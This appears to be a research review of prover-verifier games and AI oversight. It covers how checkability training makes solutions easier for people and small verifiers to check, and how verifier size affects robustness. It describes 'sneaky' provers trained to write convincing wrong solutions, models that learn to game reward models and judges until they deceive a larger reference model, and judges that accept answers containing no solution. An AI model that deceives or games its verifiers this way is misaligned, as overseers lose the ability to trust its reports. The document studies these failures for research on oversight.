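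Checkability training used no human feedback on clarity. To test whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave them to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each problem. The contractors had to decide whether the whole solution was valid, ignoring awkward language and working without a calculator or scratch paper. They were paid for completing the work and did not learn whether their judgements were right.

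The solutions came from the initial model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the correctness-only prover after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. For each problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover. They dropped about a third of the problems in each round because the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. They assigned solutions to judges at random, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones, and limited each judge to four hours to reduce learning and fatigue. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four judges who did no better than chance from the analysis.

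The judges could reliably tell right from wrong in the initial model's solutions. With the correctness-only prover, they became slower and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors. Their performance fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a user would most need to catch mistakes. With the helpful prover, the judges' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end of checkability training, its solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and its answers were right much more often.

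Length probably explains part of the difference. The correctness-only solutions were longer, and a judge with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a long solution even if every line is clear. The study doesn't show what the difference would be if judges had more time.

There is also a mismatch between the judges' task and how their replies were marked, because the judges assessed the reasoning while the grading program checked only the final answer. A judge who rejected a solution for reaching the right answer through a false step would apparently have been marked wrong.

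More important for the question of deception, the main study included no solutions from the sneaky prover. Only the ten-person pilot showed people deliberately wrong solutions. The incorrect solutions in the main study were mistakes by a prover whose task was to solve the problems correctly. The result therefore supports the claim that training against a small verifier helps people catch a large model's unintended errors.

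### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the first model's rough work into a checkable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this in 2026, again on grade-school arithmetic. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work for the verifier, with a penalty for changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers. The researchers told it the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem. If the solver was wrong, the faithful translator had to keep the wrong answer but lost reward for making it more convincing than average.

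The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. A prover that Kim and Lee trained by a method close to the 2024 one scored only 22.3%. That is a tax of almost 35 points, well above the original 20, but the two figures are hard to compare because Kim and Lee used different models, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, changed the verifier's loss and rescaled the scores in the prover's reward. They also stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They add that much of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the prover did no private reasoning before writing its proof.

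The near-zero tax is also easier to achieve than it looks, since a translator that copies the solver's answer cannot lose accuracy. Kim and Lee ran no human study to test the more important question of whether the translations are easier to check. They report that translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their printed example, about library books, the final translation correctly finds that people borrowed 42 books one day and 126 the next, then gives the total as 168 without writing out the addition. One example proves little, but this shorter solution has lost the step that a checker would want to see.

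Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, avoided the tax while training a single model. To test whether a chain of reasoning is enough to determine the answer, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to another model, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training for correctness alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. Adding sufficiency to the reward raised it while keeping accuracy about the same.

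So correctness-only training doesn't always make reasoning harder to check, and a reward for checkability need not reduce accuracy. But Yu and colleagues deliberately used a strong model as the checker, and no prover tried to deceive it. A chain of reasoning can also pass their test with some steps missing. Their reward is therefore easier for the prover to earn than the one in the 2024 game, which may be why it did so little harm to accuracy.

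### Newer models and harder problems

The 2024 result on checkability training came from one data set of easy problems. Later studies have repeated parts of it on harder material. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave progressively longer openings of each chain to two much smaller models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and recorded how often these finished the problem correctly.

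More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was slightly less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39 that barely changed after controlling for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 in usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that a weak model can follow. Roytburg and colleagues used only reasoning chains that ended in correct answers, so they tested how much the reasoning helped weak models, not whether those models could resist false arguments.

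*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) partly parallels the human result. Participants rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model trained largely by rewarding correct answers, as the least interpretable of four kinds of explanation. They rated correct reasoning generated by an algorithm highest. These ratings are opinions about clarity, whereas the 2024 study measured whether people could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

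Other researchers have extended the adversarial part of the game. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) notes that the 2024 method works only where a rule can check the answer, and applies adversarial training to the general-purpose scoring models used to train chatbots. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the contest from whole solutions to single steps of harder mathematics problems. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step as a wrong one, and a critic tries to spot the error. To confirm that the rewritten step is harmful, another model finishes the solution several times from each version. The researchers keep the rewritten step only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite.

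After two rounds of this contest, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The sneaky generator was at first too weak to challenge the critic, so Chen and colleagues matched an improved generator against the older critic to produce useful training examples. The critic and generator started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they were the same size. None of these later studies combines a deceptive prover with a verifier a thousand times smaller in compute, so the evidence on a gap that large still comes from grade-school arithmetic and GPT-4-era models.

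## What happens when the verifier is made smaller or larger

The main run of checkability training paired the prover with a verifier that had a thousandth of its compute. Kirchner and colleagues also repeated the training with the same prover and other verifiers from the GPT-4 family, at relative sizes from 10^-4 to 1. Training worked with mid-sized verifiers but failed with the smallest and largest ones.

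### A workable middle range

| Relative verifier size | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | Unstable training; weak provers that write repetitive, hard-to-read solutions | Accuracy curves for both prover roles; one printed solution |
| 10^-3 to 10^-1.8 | Much the same course of training at every size | Accuracy curves for both prover roles; the main human study, at 10^-3 only |
| 1 | No gain in the verifier's robustness over the rounds; an accurate prover whose solutions are hard to read | Accuracy curves for both prover roles; one printed solution; a pilot with ten human judges |

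The printed solution from the 10^-4 run is for the problem about Aliya's age. It opens with many near-identical sentences about introducing "useful notations" and "useful concepts". It then gives 3 × 5 as 190 dollars, adds this to 300 and gets 385 dollars. The correct answer is 45 years. Kirchner and colleagues do not say whether the prover was in the helpful or the sneaky role, so the wrong answer may be deliberate. But even a sneaky prover is rewarded for nonsense only if the verifier gives it a high score.

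A relative size of 10^-1.8 is about 1/63, so the workable range covers a factor of 16 in compute. If developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, verifiers in this range have between 1/32 and 1/8 of the prover's parameters. The edges of the range are uncertain because, for this version of the game, Kirchner and colleagues describe no verifier between 10^-4 and 10^-3 and none between 1/63 and 1, so a verifier with a tenth of the prover's compute might work well or fail completely.

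Attackers needed more training to fool the larger verifiers in the middle range, so the similar accuracy curves do not mean that all verifiers in that range are equally sound.

A second sweep covered the same range of verifier sizes but used the verifier's score alone as the prover's reward. Mid-sized verifiers again did best. Those with relative sizes between 3 × 10^-3 and 10^-2 benefited most from repeated rounds, while the equal-size verifier and those at 10^-3 or below benefited less. The smallest relative size that works well therefore seems to depend on the prover's reward as well as on the capability gap, since 10^-3 worked well in the main game but comparatively poorly in this one. The equal-size result is ambiguous, because a verifier that is hard to exploit from the start has less room to improve.

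### Whether poor settings could explain the failures

Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that training failed at the extremes because its settings were wrong for those verifiers. In the main game, they tuned the share of solutions from each past round at a relative size of 10^-3 and used the same shares everywhere else. They used the defaults from ChatGPT's training for the learning rate and several other settings. If tuning mattered a great deal, training should work best near the size used for tuning, and the range of sizes where training worked does include that size.

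However, the shares did not cause the nonsense at 10^-4 or the hard-to-read solution at equal size. Both come from round 0, when the verifier has seen only the initial prover's solutions and there are no past rounds to mix. The shares could still explain why the equal-size verifier failed to improve in later rounds, because that improvement depends on learning from past attacks. In the second sweep, Kirchner and colleagues again tuned the shares at 10^-3, yet somewhat larger verifiers gained more. The learning rate and other general settings also affect round 0, so they remain possible causes.

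The sweep also used only one set of easy problems. A verifier that can follow two or three steps of arithmetic may not be able to follow a competition proof, so harder problems would presumably require a larger verifier.

There is little evidence on how the verifier's size affects people's ability to check solutions. The main human study used solutions from the 10^-3 run. The equal-size verifier has only a pilot, in which ten people had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Any change in their accuracy between rounds could be due to practice or fatigue instead of the solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason. Although 10^-3 and 10^-1.8 produce similar training curves, nobody knows which produces solutions that are easier for people to check.

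### A verifier too weak to check

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that tuning is not the only problem. They suggest that the smallest verifier's abilities may be too limited for checking to be possible at all, but they did not test this.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's graph experiment, the smallest verifiers could not solve the task even with a trained prover's help. *Trust but Verify* reports a similar failure in language models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. The same procedure worked well on graduate-level questions in chemistry and physics. *Trust but Verify* attributes the difference to the verifier's knowledge of the subject.

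That verifier had no training for the task, though, and its weakness was a lack of knowledge, whereas grade-school arithmetic requires very little knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine kinds of problem and found that checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. Arithmetic should therefore be a favourable case for a weak verifier, and if one failed there, it would more likely be because it couldn't follow the steps.

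A verifier that can't follow the arithmetic could ruin the prover. Its scores will depend on surface features, such as phrases that happened to be more common in correct training examples. In the main game, even a correct solution receives a penalty if it scores below its batch average, so the prover has to produce more of those phrases to avoid it. The repeated "useful notations" look like a result of this process, although one sample is weak evidence.

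Measuring how well the smallest verifier separates ordinary right and wrong solutions, before the prover starts adapting to it, would help to locate the problem. If it can barely separate them, it is too weak for the job. If it separates them well, the fault lies in the training that follows.

### A prover that can predict its verifier's mistakes

For the equal-size verifier, Kirchner and colleagues conjecture instead that a prover very similar to its verifier may be able to simulate the verifier's mistakes more easily, and so keep finding new ones to exploit. They did not test this either, but they cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose experiments train a strong "student" model on labels from a weaker "supervisor".

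In many of those experiments, the student agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which shows that the student copied some errors. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistake on at least 10% of all questions. Agreement fell as the gap between the two models grew.

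This result fits the conjecture but does not establish it. The students were trained to reproduce labels, and the larger ones did so less faithfully, whereas a sneaky prover is rewarded for finding what the verifier gets wrong. A large model that does not copy a small model's errors by default might still learn to predict them if rewarded for it.

A more recent paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence that similar models make similar mistakes. It compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random guessing. Sharing an architecture raised this figure by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer by 6.6. Similar size mattered less. Each standard deviation of extra difference in size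 was associated with about 2 points less agreement, holding the other factors constant.

The models in Kirchner and colleagues' sweep all come from one family, so the large effects of architecture and developer are probably present at every verifier size. The size difference between verifier and prover changes across the sweep, and so does the verifier's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more errors. The closer match in size and the higher accuracy would both make an equal-size verifier's mistakes more like the prover's, as the conjecture requires. The sweep also covers a very wide range of sizes, so a small effect per standard deviation could add up.

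There is evidence that shared mistakes make a verifier easier to fool. Lu and colleagues had models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters check their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The problem sets included GSM8K, which Kirchner and colleagues also used. The more closely a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

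Such a bias can make a verifier much less useful. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, that falls to 69%, not much better than the 60% it would get by accepting everything.

Lu and colleagues measured this benefit of filtering. For the strongest models, it was smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when another model from the same family checked them, and largest when the checker came from a different family. Shared errors may be only part of the reason. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, two of the stronger families, already checked their work while solving in 96% and 73% of solutions, respectively, which left fewer errors for a second check to catch.

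*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more directly isolated the effect of a model judging its own errors, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how persuasive each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

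Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because in 79% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one. This suggests that an equal-size verifier might fail by solving the problem itself, making the same mistake as the prover and finding that the answers match. Most of the six models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect in this study comes mainly from a model judging its own output rather than from similarity in size.

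Using a model from another developer reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rated a small Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 10 percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

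For the same reason, combining several verifiers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated measurements gives almost the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

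### From shared errors to a failed game

These studies make it plausible that, before training, an equal-size prover already makes mistakes its verifier will accept, but they don't explain why the verifier fails to improve. Each new verifier trains on the mistakes that fooled earlier ones, which should gradually remove the shared errors. The conjecture can therefore be true only if the prover also keeps finding new errors as fast as the verifier learns to reject old ones. None of these studies tested that, because none trained one model against another.

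In Chen and colleagues' contest over single steps of mathematics, the critic improved even though the sneaky generator was the same size. This shows that a verifier can improve against a prover of its own size, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because the task was different and the generator was initially too weak.

A more direct test would pair the prover with an equal-size verifier from another model family. If shared mistakes are the problem, this verifier should gain more robustness over the rounds than one from the prover's own family. If it does no better, the cause is more likely the verifier's size or the training settings.

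The conjecture also doesn't explain why legibility was poor when the verifier and prover were the same size. A verifier as large as the prover may often be able to find the answer itself. It can then score a solution mainly by its final answer, so writing clear steps earns the prover little extra reward. The reward becomes close to the one in correctness-only training, which also produced accurate solutions that were hard to read. This would also explain why the problem appeared in round 0, before the verifier had been trained on any attacks. The explanation is compatible with the simulation conjecture, because a verifier could solve most problems alone and make the same mistakes as the prover on the rest.

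### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee used models much closer in size, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 verifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 prover. In their setup, a translator rewrites a fixed solver's work for the verifier.

In the 2024 version of the game, a prover at equilibrium always gives the right answer. Kim and Lee separate the solver from the translator. They prove that when the verifier moves first, the equilibria of this decoupled game are the combinations in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. When the solver is wrong, a sound verifier must reject the faithful translator's solution as well as the sneaky one's. The game therefore doesn't improve the solver's answers, but it should make the wrong ones detectable.

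Kim and Lee used 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translators, and sampled 16 solver solutions to each. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they trained each new verifier on outputs from all the rounds so far. They gave each round's outputs twice the weight of the previous round's, so by round 4 the newest translators supplied just over half of the training material. The sneaky translator needed more training in round 2 than in round 1 to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become more robust.

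After eight rounds, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. Accuracy was 56.9% in the game with the translator and 22.3% in the standard game. Both games used the same verifier model, so this difference is not evidence about verifier size.

Kim and Lee varied the verifier's size once, in a preliminary run with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and saw only limited improvement in the solutions' readability. They judged this by reading the outputs and report no measurements.

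### A smaller verifier that was better at arithmetic

At the start of training, the capability gap was reversed in Kim and Lee's experiment, with the verifier scoring higher on the task than the prover. The scores below for the two Qwen2 models come from the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which used GSM8K. The Llama 2 scores come from Kim and Lee, who used an expanded version of GSM8K.

| Model | Part in the game | Problems solved |
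|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | Verifier in the preliminary run | 36.5% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | Verifier | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters, untrained | Starting point for the prover, solver and translators | 9.6% |
| The same model after the standard game | Helpful prover | 22.3% |
| The same model after correctness training | Solver | 57.0% |

The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the test problems and probably the prompts differed. Kim and Lee also required the answer in a particular format, which may have lowered the untrained Llama model's scores. But a difference of almost 49 percentage points is probably too large for these factors to explain entirely. The scores also measure how well each model solves problems, which is only a rough guide to how well it checks solutions.

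In the standard game, the prover's accuracy never rose far above 22%, while the verifier's starting model could solve 58.5% of similar problems. In the decoupled game, the trained solver and the verifier's starting model performed about equally well. Neither game tested whether a weak verifier can check a prover that is better at the task. The preliminary run came closest, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored about 20 points below the trained solver. Its disappointing result fits the idea that a verifier can be too weak, but a model that solves more than a third of the problems alone should be able to check at least some of them.

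The reversed gap may also have affected how the translator learned to write. In the library books example, the final sneaky solution lists the same 42 and 126 books as the faithful one but gives the total as 126 instead of 168. Neither solution writes out the addition, so to tell them apart the verifier must work out that the two numbers should be added. A verifier that is good at arithmetic can do this and has no reason to penalize a solution for omitting the step, but a weaker one might have needed the prover to write it out.

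## How much training it takes to fool a verifier of a given size

Verifiers with similar training curves differ in how hard they are to fool. Kirchner and colleagues compared them by steps to exploit, the number of reinforcement-learning steps a new attacker needs before its wrong solutions reliably fool a fixed verifier. This number tends to rise with the verifier's size and with the number of rounds of checkability training it has been through.

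### Attacks on verifiers that have stopped learning

The sneaky prover took longer with each round of checkability training to find convincing wrong solutions, but perhaps only because it shared its network with the helpful prover. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues froze verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training and trained new provers to fool them. These new provers shared no weights with a helpful prover. The researchers did this with each of the three rewards they had tried in training.

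| Attacker's reward | What the attack tests | When it counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | Whether the verifier still resists when the two roles do not share weights | 95% of the attacker's solutions are incorrect, and these score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round |
| CGC | Whether resistance carries over to a reward that played no part in the verifier's training | The same |
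| Verifier score only | Whether the verifier withstands direct optimisation of its score | Fewer than 20% of the attacker's solutions are correct |

The attackers needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. At a relative size of 10^-2, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against any verifier after round 0. At 10^-3, the SRC and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4. The verifiers at 10^-2 may have only about three times as many parameters as those at 10^-3.

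Kirchner and colleagues list a fixed 4,000 steps per round for this experiment. That figure probably refers to the training that produced the verifiers, since the attacks ran for up to 8,000 steps. If so, the 10^-2 verifiers resisted attackers that trained for twice as long as the provers used to train those verifiers.

The CGC attack apparently stopped working on the 10^-3 verifiers sooner than the other two attacks did. This may be due more to a weak attack than to strong verifiers. Under CGC, the sneaky prover learns to be wrong before it learns to be convincing, so it may run out of training steps before it becomes convincing.

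### What a step count measures

Steps to exploit measures how much training one kind of attack takes. Kirchner and colleagues interpret the increase to mean that training a prover to fool the verifier requires more compute. But surviving 8,000 steps gives only a lower bound on the training required, for a particular starting model, prompt and learning rate. The same attack might succeed after 9,000 steps, and a different one might succeed immediately.

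The attackers also learned only from the verifier's scores. Someone with access to the verifier's weights could calculate which changes to a solution would raise its score. In their visual search task, Anil and colleagues found no failures by retraining the prover, but found a few this way. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete and that a fuller test would include standard attacks both with and without access to the weights.

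The criterion for success is also demanding, because it uses average scores. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions average 2.0. An attacker whose wrong solutions score 2.5 on a tenth of the problems and 0 on the rest averages only 0.25. The attack counts as a failure, even though soundness requires that no wrong solution score higher than a typical correct one.

The target for the SRC and CGC attacks also changes between rounds because it depends on the helpful prover's scores. If the helpful prover becomes more convincing, an attacker has to reach a higher score, so some of the increase in steps could come from a better helpful prover instead of a stricter verifier. The score-only attack avoids this problem because its criterion is the attacker's accuracy, but it never rewards the attacker for being wrong. If right and wrong solutions can score equally well, the attacker may keep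 giving right ones, and the attack will fail even though the verifier also accepts wrong ones.

The amount of training it takes to fool a verifier also depends on chance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a model trained against one judge on mathematics problems. Training collapsed in five of ten runs with different random seeds, so a step count from a single run could be misleading.

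### Picking the best of many solutions

Kirchner and colleagues ran a second test without further training. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem from the helpful prover at the end of a round. From these they took n solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the one with the highest verifier score was correct. The even split prevents a more accurate prover from improving the result just by supplying fewer wrong solutions. A verifier that scored at random would pick a correct solution half the time at any n.

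A verifier's rare mistakes matter more as n grows. Suppose a verifier ranks solutions perfectly, except that it scores 1% of wrong solutions above every right one. Given one right and one wrong solution, it picks the right one 99% of the time. Given 100 of each, it succeeds only if none of the wrong ones is in that 1%, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. Gupta and Joshi cite a related theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues, which shows that the accuracy selection can reach depends on how the verifier behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers, and that tests on a few samples cannot predict this.

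The verifiers did better on this balanced best-of-n test in later rounds. However, each verifier judged the helpful prover from its own round, so the solutions may also have become easier to judge. The problems could change from round to round too, because a problem counts only if the prover produces at least n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect solutions to it. The wrong solutions were the helpful prover's mistakes, which nobody had optimised to deceive.

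### Repeated training on the score alone

In the score-only version of the game, each round ends when the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 steps, falls below 20%. The length of a round therefore shows how many steps the prover took to exploit the verifier.

The rounds generally became longer, although the verifier with a relative size of 10^-3 lost some of its gains. Up to a relative size of 10^-2, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to withstand the attack for all 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues call this "perfect" robustness, but it means only that the attack had not succeeded when the run reached its limit. With larger verifiers, the prover's accuracy also rose higher before it began to decline.

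Resistance to this attack did not always carry over to others. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked the resulting verifiers with the SRC and CGC rewards, at relative sizes of 10^-3 and 3 × 10^-3, the number of steps needed to exploit them increased over the rounds in some cases but not in others. Verifiers from the main game became harder to exploit under all three rewards, possibly because a prover rewarded only for its score has no incentive to look for wrong solutions in particular, so the verifier trained against it sees a narrower range of them.

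### Why the largest verifiers gained little

The equal-size verifier gained little or nothing from repeated rounds in either version of the game, even though it should presumably do best if larger verifiers are harder to exploit.

These findings are compatible because the gain depends on the starting point. A verifier that withstands 5,000 steps in every round gains nothing, while one that goes from 500 to 4,000 gains a lot but is still easier to fool. The limit on steps can also hide progress, since a verifier that withstands 8,000 steps in round 0 cannot show any improvement. The attack results that Kirchner and colleagues highlight are for relative sizes of 10^-3 and 10^-2, so the advantage of size may not extend to verifiers as large as the prover.

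Research on reward models can help check whether anything special happens when the prover and verifier are the same size. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers use its score to train chatbots. Optimising a model against that score is essentially the score-only attack. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this process fails. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

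Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. Writing d for its square root, they found that the large model's score after reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial benefit of training, and β how quickly exploitation erodes it. The value of α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak a lot. If α/β is 2, the peak is at a KL divergence of e², or about 7.4. Reducing β by a fifth moves it to e³, or about 20.

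The reward models ranged from 1/400 to 2.5 times the size of the model they were training, and the trend continued smoothly when the reward model was the larger of the two. Gao and colleagues also trained two even smaller reward models, but these performed little better than chance and did not fit the trend. Their failure resembles that of the smallest verifiers in the prover-verifier game.

None of these reward models learned from the attacks against it. Gao and colleagues did, however, work out what retraining should achieve. Suppose the language model covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a reward model trained on fresh data before each one. If α and β stay constant, adding up the stages gives

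R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit of retraining is therefore βd log k. For a given amount of optimisation, this benefit is smaller for larger reward models because their β is smaller, meaning they are harder to exploit from the start.

This explains only part of the equal-size result. In the same formula, retraining multiplies the distance at the peak by k for any β, so even a large scorer should become harder to exploit. If the equal-size verifier really made no progress, there must be another cause, perhaps unsuitable training settings or errors it shares with the prover. The formula also implies that the smallest scorers gain most from retraining, but Kirchner and colleagues found that verifiers at 10^-3 and below gained less than mid-sized ones. Presumably verifiers that small are too weak to learn enough from the attacks.

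Gao and colleagues also warned that their trends might not hold for models capable of actively manipulating the reward model, which they thought theirs were too weak to do. A sneaky prover has instructions to deceive and earns reward for it, so their smooth curves may not describe it well.

### Scorer size in newer experiments

In most results from 2026, larger scorers took longer to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores that a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to chatbot answers. They then used these judges to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the judge gave a score directly, all the language models were exploiting it by the end of training, whatever its size. Most earned the maximum score from their judge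 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges generally delayed this and allowed the gpt-oss-120b scores to reach a higher peak first.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned before giving a score. These models learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well. It gave them high scores, which made reasoning judges seem to solve the problem until the researchers read the outputs. One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

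Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had found an effective strategy. A test limited to 700 steps would have missed this exploit. Steps in this experiment are not equivalent to steps in the 2024 attacks, but an attack can make little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using judges both smaller and larger than the writer, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. When judges gave a verdict without reasoning, those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced writers with peak Elo ratings, which are based on wins in pairwise comparisons, of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Larger judges therefore continued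 to produce better writers well beyond the writer's own size. When judges reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better writer than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1,507 against 1,451.

Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, this one gives no sign that equal size is harmful in itself. But Raychev and colleagues did not retrain their judges on the writer's attacks, so they did not test the part of the game in which the equal-size verifier failed. And they measured writing quality, which is only indirectly related to how many steps it takes to fool a judge.

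Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also compared verifiers of different sizes, on tasks that unit tests normally check. Training levelled off at a best reward of 0.704 against a verifier with 4 billion parameters and 0.871 against one with 30 billion.

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test is a limited guide to how well it works in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out data were equally robust, whatever their size. The newer experiments contradict this. In Raychev and colleagues' study, reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often at every size, but judges without reasoning trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. One partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. These rankings depend on the reference model,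 which gives verdicts without reasoning. When another model compared stories from two of the eight pairings, it chose those by writers trained with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

Liu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But only models trained with the reasoning judge received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, even though their answers were deceptive.

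The amount of training data also limits how far anyone can safely optimise against a scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. At every size, the achievable improvement grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M.

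Their theory explains why the data term grows so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so at most the data can help identify the best of these. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). If all the answers are relevant, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only about 10%.

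The theory assumes that whoever chooses the comparisons knows nothing about how good the answers are. Checkability training violates this assumption by design, by collecting wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly, so the limit need not apply.

### Judges without training for the task

The scorers in these experiments learned their task from examples. Many developers instead use a general-purpose language model as a judge, and the size of such a judge is a poor guide to its robustness. Gupta and Joshi conclude that larger judges are "not reliably safer", citing *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Zhao and colleagues asked models to decide whether a response matched a known correct answer. They tested ten responses that contained no solution, on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage that each judge wrongly accepted.

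| Judge | Average, all five sets | Highest rate for one response on one set | Average on grade-school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9 | 92.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 21.5 |
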